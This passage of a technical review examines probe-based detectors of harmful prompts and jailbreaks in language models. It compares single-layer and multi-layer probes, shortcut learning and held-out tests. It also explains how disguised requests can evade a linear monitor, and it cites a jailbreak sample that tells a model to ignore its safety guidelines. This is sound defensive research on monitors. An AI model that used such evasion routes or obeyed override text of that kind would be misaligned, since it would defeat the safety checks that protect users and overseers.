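where $D(f)$ is the detection rate at false-alarm rate $f$. Most of that range has no practical use, since no company would flag half of its harmless prompts. At such high rates any reasonable detector catches nearly everything, so two detectors differ mainly at the low end. Suppose one detector leads by 7 points at every false-alarm rate up to 20% and has no lead above that. Its AUROC is higher by just 0.07 × 0.20, or 0.014. Geometry-Lite's measured leads were close to this, at 6.8 points for a 1% false-alarm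 rate, 7.9 for 3% and 6.4 for 5%.

At a 3% false-alarm rate, the best single layer would catch 5,640 of 10,000 harmful prompts, and Geometry-Lite, which reads more layers, would catch 6,430. In the earlier example of a busy service, Geometry-Lite's false alarms would still outnumber its correct ones by about 47 to 1.

The gain at 3% is fairly dependable, because both Geometry-Lite and the stacked linear probes beat the best single layer in all nine models. The gain is smaller on the hard subset, as the following detection rates show.

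| Prompts | False-alarm rate | Best single layer | Linear probes, stacked | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 34.1% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| All | 3% | 56.4% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| All | 5% | 68.6% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Hard subset | 1% | 20.0% | 18.7% | 20.6% |
| Hard subset | 3% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Hard subset | 5% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 48.4% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate on hard prompts, reading all the layers had almost no benefit. In Gemma-2-27B, the single layer caught 26% of the harmful prompts, while Geometry-Lite caught 12%. These figures are imprecise because each hard test set contained only about 400 prompts. If half were harmless, a 1% false-alarm rate would allow only two false alarms, so one or two unusual prompts could change the threshold substantially.

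Sim and Park also tested the detectors on the 30% of prompts for which the single-layer probe was least certain. On these prompts, the single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and Geometry-Lite had 0.826. The test shows that other layers contain useful information about prompts that are ambiguous from one layer alone. But it exaggerates Geometry-Lite's general advantage, because the prompts were selected for being hard for the single-layer probe, which doesn't make them equally hard for Geometry-Lite.

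### Prompts from an unfamiliar benchmark

When the researchers left a benchmark out of training, Geometry-Lite's AUROC lead over the best single layer grew from 0.014 to 0.056. Nearly two-thirds of that larger lead came from two benchmarks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them, AUROC was 0.835 with the single layer and 0.990 with Geometry-Lite. On DoNotAnswer, the scores were 0.880 and 0.974, while on BeaverTails they were only 0.754 and 0.763.

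The crude group-average readings also did much better in this test. Stacked across layers, they matched the stacked linear probes, and on ToxicChat they scored 0.877 against the probes' 0.799. To see why, Sim and Park measured how far apart the harmful and harmless scores were at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. On new benchmarks, the linear probes kept only 43% of the separation they had in training. The group-average readings started with much less separation but kept all of it on average. A linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights that can fit peculiarities of its training prompts, while the difference between two averages leaves far less room for this.

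The test with left-out benchmarks did not include a group-average detector that reads one layer. Such a detector might have beaten the single-layer linear probe because it would be less closely fitted to the training data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on unfamiliar prompts comes from reading more layers.

Even the detectors that read all layers performed poorly on hard, unfamiliar benchmarks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Geometry-Lite caught 29% of harmful prompts from the three hard benchmarks, and a version that used only the distances to the group averages caught 37.5%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Geometry-Lite caught about 10%.

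### Position and change across the layers

A detector that reads every layer could use each hidden state's position, or how far it lies on the harmful side, and the change from one layer to the next. Sim and Park found that position accounts for almost all of Geometry-Lite's performance. The position features alone had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.955 for the full set. Features that measured movement towards the harmful side reached 0.900 alone and added almost nothing to the position features. Across 23,481 predictions, adding the features for change and shape corrected 108 errors and introduced 62.

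They also tested a small neural network that received only the changes between layers, and it did fairly well (AUROC 0.945). This is weak evidence that the changes themselves matter, because they add up to the difference between the first and final hidden states. The network could therefore recover much of the hidden states' position by summing them.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* argues for the importance of change. Its detector, HERALD, uses LDA to find a harm direction $v_l$ at each layer, then computes the cosine similarity between that direction and the prompt's hidden state at the last token:

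$$p_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert v_l \rVert}.$$

The values $p_1$ to $p_L$ form a curve across the layers. HERALD reduces this curve to seven numbers: its final value, its average, its total rise, its curvature, the share of steps at which it rises, the layer where it first passes a threshold (the onset layer), and its value at that layer. A neural network with 288 parameters classifies the prompt from these numbers.

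Suppose a model has five layers and two prompts have the following curves:

- Prompt A: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4
- Prompt B: 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.4

A detector that reads only the last layer gives both prompts a score of 0.4. HERALD can distinguish them because A's score rises at all four steps and averages 0.2, while B's rises at two steps and averages 0.08.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks looked more like prompt A. Their curves rose at 83% of steps on average, compared with 49% for harmless prompts. Curves passed the threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks, 14 for plain harmful requests, and 19 for prompts involving social stereotypes.

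The paper attributes this to jailbreaks hiding their intent at first and revealing it gradually, which confuses the order of the words with the order of the layers. The curve follows one token through the layers, and that token can draw on the whole prompt from the first layer. Gradual recognition would also produce a late onset, but the onset is early. The early layers might instead be responding to the unusual wording of a jailbreak.

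HERALD detects harmful prompts only slightly better than a single layer does. The F1 scores below are averages over eight prompt sets, and the best layer is the one that scored highest on validation data.

| What the detector used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's value | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All values, without the seven features | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
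| HERALD | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

HERALD scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than the best single layer. The paper also reports a lead of 1.8 points on OLMo2-7B, but this compares an average over seven sets of prompts with an average over eight. On the same seven sets, the lead is about 1.0 point. The paper emphasises larger gains, but these are over two weaker detectors that read hidden states in simpler ways.

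The paper compares HERALD with four guard models, which the main results label only A to D and an appendix identifies as Aegis 2.0, MD-Judge, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 3. On WildJailbreak, HERALD beat all four only with OLMo2-7B, where it scored 98.4 and the best guard model scored 96.9. With the other three models, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8, below both ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 3. The paper's text incorrectly claims that HERALD beat all four with every model.

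HERALD's training data also shares a source with WildJailbreak. On 412 jailbreaks selected to differ from that training data, HERALD's lead on OLMo2-7B over the best guard model fell from 1.5 points to 0.9.

The paper gives Llama Guard 3 an average of 87.8, below HERALD's best average of 89.3. But the eight scores listed for Llama Guard 3 average 90.3, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. HERALD takes far less compute to run, but these results don't show that it is more accurate than the best guard model.

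### Whether the two findings conflict

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* and Sim and Park disagree partly because they classify features differently. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* classifies HERALD's total rise as a change feature, but Sim and Park put Geometry-Lite's equivalent feature, the net change from the first layer to the last, in the position group.

The onset layer is also closely related to position. If a curve rises steadily through 32 layers and passes the threshold at layer 8, it stays above the threshold for 25 layers. Geometry-Lite captures nearly the same information by measuring the share of layers on the harmful side, which Sim and Park count as position. HERALD has fewer position features than Geometry-Lite, so the onset layer may give HERALD information that Geometry-Lite already has.

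The evidence for the onset layer's special importance is also inconsistent. On OLMo2-7B, adding this layer as the last feature raised HERALD's score by 0.2 points, from 89.1 to 89.3, but removing it from the finished detector lowered the score by 0.9 points, to 88.4. Both comparisons should measure nearly the same effect.

Sim and Park's conclusion is better supported because they tested more models, separated the groups of features directly, and found the same ranking on familiar, hard and held-out benchmarks. Change may still help with particular prompts, but neither study shows that a developer would lose much by ignoring it.

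HERALD's harm directions do seem to affect refusal, which is separate from detection. Researchers removed the direction at a single layer while models processed 200 jailbreaks. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0% when they removed it at the layer where the curve rose most steeply, usually between layers 14 and 18. Refusals fell only to 89.0% at layer 4 and 88.0% at layer 30. This supports the claim that the direction causally affects refusal in the middle of that model. But the model still refused most of the jailbreaks, so most refusals did not require the direction at that layer.

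### A signal that falls in the late layers

Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reported a different pattern for jailbreaks in a LessWrong post about Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. He wrote 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a harmful or jailbroken variant, and a paraphrase of the base. At each of the model's 80 layers, he measured how much further the variant's hidden state was from the base than the paraphrase's was:

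$$\text{signal}_l = d_l(\text{base}, \text{variant}) - d_l(\text{base}, \text{paraphrase}),$$

where $d_l$ is one minus the cosine similarity at layer $l$. For ordinary harmful prompts, the signal peaked between layers 75 and 77 and lost only 6% to 13% by the last layer. For the 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

This need not contradict HERALD's steadily rising curves, because HERALD measures alignment with a learned harm direction, while Hoffend measures any difference between two prompts. In one of his published examples, the base prompt is "How do I break into a car?" and the variant puts a fake system instruction to ignore safety guidelines before the same question. The request is identical, so the distance between the prompts reflects the added instruction. That distance might shrink in late layers because the model is preparing similar replies to both prompts.

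Hoffend suggests that the model may recognise a jailbreak and then override that recognition, but he acknowledges that unusual formatting could produce the same pattern. He did not test harmless requests with similar formatting. His result is a reason for developers to check middle layers as well as the last one, but it isn't good evidence that the harm signal disappears.

### Jailbreaks that a last-token probe misses

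HERALD and Geometry-Lite read many layers but only at the last token, so both could miss evidence in earlier tokens. When researchers added 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreaks, HERALD's F1 score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.3 to 81.5.

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes for three models on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak template.

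| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

XSTest's harmless prompts resemble dangerous requests, so lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would also cause even more false alarms. Making the probes larger did not reliably help. With 16 times as many internal units, the share of jailbreaks caught rose by 5.8 percentage points in Llama but fell by 7.9 in OLMo3.

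Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens from the same pass through the model. He could locate the original request inside 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, and in all 279 the probe gave a high score to at least one token in the request. In Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

When Doda used the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the detector caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so a high score at an earlier position may be weak evidence of harm.

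A detector that considered the whole sequence of tokens was more selective. Doda compressed each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that switches between a few unseen states, each with its own typical values. The detector's score for a prompt of $T$ tokens is

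$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\right],$$

where $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of compressed hidden states and each $p$ is the probability that one of the models assigns to it. A high score means that the sequence fits the harmful model better.

Adding information from earlier tokens recovered 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3, without a second pass through the model. False alarms on XSTest also fell, to between 6% and 15%. The gain came from reading more tokens, so it doesn't show that more layers are necessary.

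The detector may still have recognised something other than harm. Doda did not test harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates, so a detector that reacted to long or unusual prompts would also have scored well. He had trained it only on plain prompts, so it could not have learned to associate the templates with harm. But in all three models, the detector tended to score longer XSTest prompts as more harmful, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48, so length could account for some of the recovered jailbreaks.

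## What a single-layer detector has learned to recognise

A probe can reach high accuracy without using harmfulness if the harmful and harmless training prompts also differ in length, phrasing or topic. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al.) investigates how far probes for harmful prompts rely on such shortcuts.

### Near-perfect probes on unfamiliar prompts

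The probes were support vector machines trained on the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from up to 500 harmful prompts from one collection and up to 500 harmless prompts from another. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

For a harder test, the researchers trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then ran the probes on three collections not used in training, the harmless Dolly and the harmful HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows how much of each collection the probes flagged in three of the models.

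| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
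| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. An overly strict threshold could explain low detection rates but not this result, which would not occur at any threshold if harmful prompts generally had higher scores. One plausible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly commands, so a probe could do well in training by treating questions as harmful. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

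### Phrasing and trigger words

The researchers next trained a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, on the same collections. It counts single words, or runs of two or three words, and estimates how much more often each occurs in harmful prompts, without using hidden states. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to pass the standard test. This doesn't show that the probes rely on vocabulary, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

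A more direct test of the probes used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that recognises harm should classify the rewritten prompts as harmless. Across three models, four collections of harmful prompts and two harmless training sets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

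GPT-4o then changed the phrasing of the harmless rewrites but kept their content. Most of the false alarms disappeared, as these results for AdvBench show.

| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns, meaning the typical phrasing and structure of the harmful prompts. The evidence for this is good but has two gaps. Some rewrites were probably odd English, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", and paraphrasing may have removed the oddness along with the pattern. The experiment also did not include paraphrases of the harmful originals. If the probes still flagged those, it would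 show that they had learned something besides phrasing.

The second shortcut is relying on trigger words, such as "kill". The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent requests.

A false alarm can also come from the model's own refusal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and the detector Latent Guard flagged it only when reading the end of the instruction. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the detector flagged it only when reading the template tokens after the instruction. The word "murder" seems to have triggered the first false alarm, while the second reflects the model's mistaken refusal.

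To see which errors each shortcut would cause, suppose the harmful training prompts all begin with "Write a step-by-step guide" and contain words such as "bomb" or "kill", while the harmless ones are short questions without such words.

| New request | Harmful? | Probe that learned phrasing | Probe that learned trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a step-by-step guide to building a bomb" | Yes | Caught | Caught |
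| "Write a step-by-step guide to baking bread" | No | False alarm | Passed |
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | No | Passed | False alarm |
| "My neighbour is away. Which window could I open without her noticing?" | Yes | Missed | Missed |

A test made up of prompts like the first one would give both probes a perfect detection rate.

The models can provide better information than these probes extracted. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. But the reported test did not include the harmless rewrites, so it doesn't show whether the models would avoid the probes' mistakes.

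### How a shortcut can make a layer look critical

These results weaken the usual evidence for the separation claim. Suppose a model represents phrasing most clearly at layer 5 and harmfulness most clearly at layer 20. If phrasing and harmfulness always go together in the training prompts, probes at both layers will be almost perfect, and the layer 5 probe may score slightly higher. A researcher could then call layer 5 security-critical, even though its probe would miss a harmful request with different phrasing.

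Wang and colleagues found accuracy of 94% to 98% even at the first layer, on familiar data in three models. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval detected 33% to 47% of AdvBench in the base versions of those models and 34% to 43% in the chat versions. Safety training therefore seems to contribute little to the signal these probes used.

A layer can look critical because it reveals which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a classifier to identify each prompt's source from the model's hidden states. The classifier was right 89% of the time with the raw hidden states and 96.6% of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of mostly zero values. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of them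 was enough to label its prompts correctly.

### Controls that separate harm from a shortcut

The easiest control to run is a classifier that takes only the text as input, trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe. Only the margin by which the probe outperforms this classifier is evidence that the hidden states add anything. A probe on the token vectors before the first layer serves a similar purpose.

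Another control is to match harmful and harmless prompts by wording. XSTest contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so a detector can't tell them apart by the word "kill". The prompts also need to be matched by topic. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) sorts 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and matches them with harmless prompts on the same subjects, such as defensive cybersecurity for hacking. It reports that this matching failed as a baseline for removing refusal from models, but detection is a different task, and the same design would help to show whether a probe responds to hacking as a topic or to the intent to cause harm.

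Researchers can also leave an entire dataset out of training and test the probe on it. A probe that has learned the quirks of its training sources will tend to score worse on this test. Finally, they can train an identical probe on arbitrary labels. If it does equally well, the original score reflects memorisation or the structure of the dataset.

A proper test of the separation claim would apply these controls to every layer and judge each layer by how far its probe outperformed the controls on matched, unfamiliar prompts.

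### Whether better training data solves the problem

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two collections, which makes shortcuts especially easy to learn. A fair objection is that a company would use more varied data. Fomin tested this case by training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Across four models, AUROC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

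This is much better than the collapse in *False Sense of Security*, though the two studies used different measures. Broader data evidently helps, but it doesn't remove the shortcuts. To find them, Fomin measured how much of its weight each sparse-autoencoder feature kept when a dataset was missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.2 when the Enron emails are left out, $r_j$ is at most 0.1, and the feature probably depends on those emails. By this test, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. The measure may overcount, because a feature that detects a real attack found in only one dataset would also lose its weight. Adversarial training, removing dataset-related directions, reweighting prompts and balancing the classes all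 failed to close the gap.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to classify the input, then had the probe read one token at the end of that instruction. They left out each of nine harmful datasets in turn. Across three models, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 without the instruction, and adding it raised the average by up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked nearly as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

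This shows that the appended text needn't contain attack vocabulary. They argue that it also rules out trigger words as the source of the gain, but the prompts themselves still contain attack vocabulary, and their benchmarks include no set like XSTest. At a 1% false-alarm rate, naming the real classes raised average detection in Llama-3.1-8B from about 31% to 51%, which is a useful improvement, but the probe still missed about half of the harmful prompts.

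Training on harder negatives, which are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, addresses reliance on trigger words more directly. Tsatsos (2026) trained single-layer probes on XSTest in four base models for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. To test the probes on one type of prompt, such as figurative language, he left that type and its harmful counterparts out of training. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

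| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

The XSTest results are the best evidence here that a probe at one layer can detect more than vocabulary. But most of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench in two of the four models. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts also caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some apparent errors may be mislabelled prompts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

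### Training one layer on physical risks as well

Harmful requests without trigger words are a particular problem for language models that plan tasks for robots. "Ignite the curtain" is openly dangerous, while "microwave an egg" is dangerous only because of its physical effect. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first type a textual jailbreak and the second a physical jailbreak, although neither has to be disguised. Their detector, PRISM, is a linear probe on one layer, trained on both types together.

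They tested it on 600 household tasks in four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Dangerous tasks in training | Textual risks caught | Physical risks caught | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual only | 87–91% | 20–33% | 0% |
| Physical only | 68–85% | 77–81% | 0% |
| Both (PRISM) | 94–97% | 79–82% | 12–14% |

A probe trained only on textual risks transferred poorly to physical ones. The researchers had sorted the dangerous tasks into types using a list of 25 keywords, which gave that probe an unusually clear set of trigger words to learn. Training on both textual and physical risks, as PRISM does, fixed most of the problem. Part of the gain may come from a looser threshold, since only PRISM flagged any harmless tasks.

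Vocabulary still explains much of PRISM's performance on these tasks. A text-only classifier reached 79.8% accuracy and caught 70% of the physical risks, while PRISM reached 86.2% and caught 81% in the smallest model. A stricter test therefore used 10,000 instructions to put one of 48 objects in one of 38 places. The danger depends on the combination, so neither the object nor the place is enough to predict it. On this set, the text-only classifier and a probe on the initial token vectors both scored at chance.

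A probe at layer 25 of the 3-billion-parameter model scored an AUROC of 0.905 when the researchers split the instructions at random. But a control probe trained on arbitrary labels for the same combinations reached 0.735, so memorisation accounted for some of that score. When they kept every test combination out of training, the probe scored 0.718 and the control 0.398. The control fell below chance because the data were balanced. If a fork is unsafe in half of its combinations and one unsafe combination is missing from training, the remaining examples make forks look slightly safer than they are.

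This is good evidence that layer 25 carries some information about physical danger beyond the words. On a fixed subset of 2,000 instructions, the probe missed 31% of the dangerous ones and flagged 35% of the safe ones, so the signal is too weak to use alone. The researchers had chosen layer 25 using the random split, so 0.718 may be slightly too high.

PRISM also did well on two other safety datasets, with AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.906, but the researchers trained a new probe on each. They describe this as replication, and the results don't show that a probe trained on one dataset works on another. They also didn't test whether training on two types of risk helps detect a third. For now, the evidence supports adding each important type of risk to the training data.

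### Whether reading more layers would help

Adding layers to a detector does not help if they all carry the same shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained separate probes at the first, middle and last layers of three models. The probes caught fewer than half of the AdvBench prompts at every layer tested: 23% to 33% at the first, 32% to 46% at the middle and 34% to 43% at the last.

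The score at layer $l$ can be written roughly as

$$s_l = a_l H + b_l S + \varepsilon_l,$$

where $H$ is the harm signal, $S$ is the shortcut and $\varepsilon_l$ is error specific to that layer. Averaging the scores reduces the layer-specific errors but leaves the shortcut in place. A detector could do better by subtracting one layer from another. If layer 2 carries only $S$ and layer 20 carries $H + S$, the difference between them is $H$. But if $H$ and $S$ always occur together in training, layer 20 already fits the labels perfectly, and the detector has no reason to learn the subtraction.

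Detectors that read different layers or token positions can make different errors, so combining layers can improve accuracy. Geometry-Lite, for instance, had its largest lead over a single layer on benchmarks left out of training. Fomin found that no layer or token position was best on every unfamiliar dataset. At the last layer, reading the final template token instead of the end of the user's message raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on a set of email attacks from 71% to 29%. To learn which reading to rely on, a detector needs training prompts that include harmful requests without the usual harmful phrasing and harmless requests with it.

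## Why a detector at one layer can miss harmful processing

A detector that relies on a shortcut makes errors even when nobody is trying to avoid it. An attacker can go looking for those errors, and the security claim holds only if they are hard to find. The argument against relying on one layer has four steps:

1. A linear probe reduces a hidden state of several thousand numbers to one score.
2. Other parts of the hidden state can carry a harmful request without raising that score.
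3. Later layers can act on those parts.
4. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model will refuse, or that it has failed to understand the request.

The conclusion is only that harmful prompts can get low scores. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens and how hard such prompts are to find.

### What a linear probe leaves unread

The first step follows from the probe's formula, $s = w \cdot h + b$. If the hidden state changes by some vector $d$ at right angles to $w$, then

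$$w \cdot (h + d) + b = w \cdot h + b = s.$$

The hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to $w$. Moving the hidden state any distance along these directions does not change the score.

That count proves little by itself, because most of those directions probably carry topic, grammar and other information unrelated to harm, and a detector needs only one good direction. The argument also needs evidence that harmful requests leave traces outside the direction a probe uses.

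In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied four small chat models and, in each, computed harm directions at the same layer in two ways. One used the hidden state of the last template token, and the other used the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate across all tokens. The two directions were about 73° apart, so removing one would delete only about 9% of the other's squared length. Yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even when he applied each direction to the representation used to compute the other.

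Another result in the same work counts against the argument. Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction from the highest-value readings and trained a new probe on what was left. The average AUROC fell to 0.598, close to chance. With a fixed way of reading the tokens, then, nearly all of the signal a linear probe could use lay along one direction. But the prompts were plainly worded, and a jailbreak may affect the hidden state differently.

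Doda's last-token probes allow a more direct check. They first compress the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 64, so they use more than a single direction. Doda subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless training prompts from that of the jailbreaks the probes missed. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of this difference lay in the part of the hidden state that the probes use, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for plain harmful prompts. A random direction would have about 1.6% (64/4,096) of its squared length there.

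The missed jailbreaks therefore differed from harmless prompts, but mostly in ways the probes barely detected. Some of that difference must come from the jailbreak templates, so the result doesn't show that the part the probes missed encodes the harmful request.

A probe can also depend on different parts of the hidden state for different kinds of harm. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examines a probe that classifies records of AI agents' behaviour using 2,560 numbers from one layer. For harmful content, 16 of those numbers accounted for half of the score difference between matched safe and unsafe records, but the same 16 accounted for only 0.7% of the difference for unsafe tool use. Training a probe on one kind of harm would therefore do little to increase its weights on the numbers that reveal the other. However, the count of 16 may understate how many numbers the probe uses, because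 contributions can be negative, and a few large positive ones can reach half the total while many of the others cancel out.

### What later layers can use

The third step depends on how information passes between layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer can send different information to different later layers by storing it in different subspaces, or sets of directions within the hidden state. An attention head often works with only 64 dimensions, so two heads can read the same hidden state and respond to different parts of it.

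According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), one component can influence a later one only if the directions it writes to align with those the later one reads. This condition does not involve the direction that the probe reads. Developers usually train the probe after the model is finished, so the later layers have not learned to depend on that direction.

*Talking Heads* describes two language models that write features into low-dimensional subspaces, where later layers read them. One such subspace in GPT-2 had three dimensions. The task was to ignore certain items in a text, so this is evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that models process harmful requests this way. The closest evidence about harmful requests is the earlier finding that harmfulness and refusal are partly separate signals, since a prompt can lower one and leave the other high.

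### Reading the wrong layer or the wrong direction

A hidden state with three numbers can show two ways a probe can fail. Suppose the probe reads only the first number and flags anything above 2. A plainly worded harmful request produces the state (4, 1, 0), which the probe flags. A disguised version produces (0.5, 1, 3). The request is now encoded in the third number, which the probe doesn't read, so the prompt passes with a score of 0.5.

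The next layer might copy the third number into the first by adding (3, 0, 0), which gives (3.5, 1, 3). A second probe on the first number would then detect the prompt, which would mean the original probe was reading the wrong layer.

Alternatively, the later layers might use the third number directly and leave the first unchanged. The state then stays at (0.5, 1, 3) while the model writes a harmful answer. A probe on the first number will miss this prompt however many layers the detector reads, because the probe reads the wrong direction.

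| What the next layer does | State after it | First number, next layer | Sum of first and third numbers, original layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the third number into the first | (3.5, 1, 3) | 3.5, flagged | 3.5, flagged |
| Leaves the first number alone | (0.5, 1, 3) | 0.5, passes | 3.5, flagged |

The last column shows that a better probe at the original layer would have worked in both cases. This is true whenever the layer in between is linear. If that layer adds $Ah$ to the hidden state, where $A$ is a matrix, a probe after it computes

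$$w \cdot (h + Ah) + b = (w + A^{\top}w) \cdot h + b.$$

The right-hand side is a different linear probe at the original layer. A later layer gives a linear detector something new only if the layers in between do something nonlinear or bring in information from other tokens. Real layers do both, but how much this helps detect a disguised request varies from case to case.

A developer would also have to know that the third number matters. If every harmful prompt in training produced a state like (4, 1, 0), nothing in training would teach the probe to use the third number. And if some harmless prompts produce states such as (0, 1, 3), the better probe will flag those prompts too.

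### The information is still in the layer

The strongest objection to this argument is that the layer's hidden states still contain the request. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally states the premise that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and token positions. The hidden states of all the prompt's tokens after one layer therefore determine everything that later layers compute from the prompt. If the model then writes a harmful answer, whatever leads it to do so must already be in those states.

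*The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, proves that reading more layers cannot add information. For layers $l_1 < l_2 < \dots < l_k$, the result can be written as

$$I(Z_{l_1}, Z_{l_2}, \dots, Z_{l_k};\, Y) = I(Z_{l_1};\, Y),$$

where $Z_l$ is the complete output of layer $l$, $Y$ is the property to be predicted, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof needs only the assumption that each layer's output is a fixed function of the previous layer's. A detector with access to layers 10, 20 and 30 has no more information than a detector with access to layer 10 alone, as long as both can read every token.

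The condition about tokens matters because most probes read only the last token. At layer 11, attention can add information from earlier tokens that was not yet in the last token's hidden state at layer 10.

In principle, even the last token's final hidden state may be enough to identify the whole prompt, including any harmful request in it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never give the last token the same final hidden state. The proof covers models that start from random weights and use standard training methods. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

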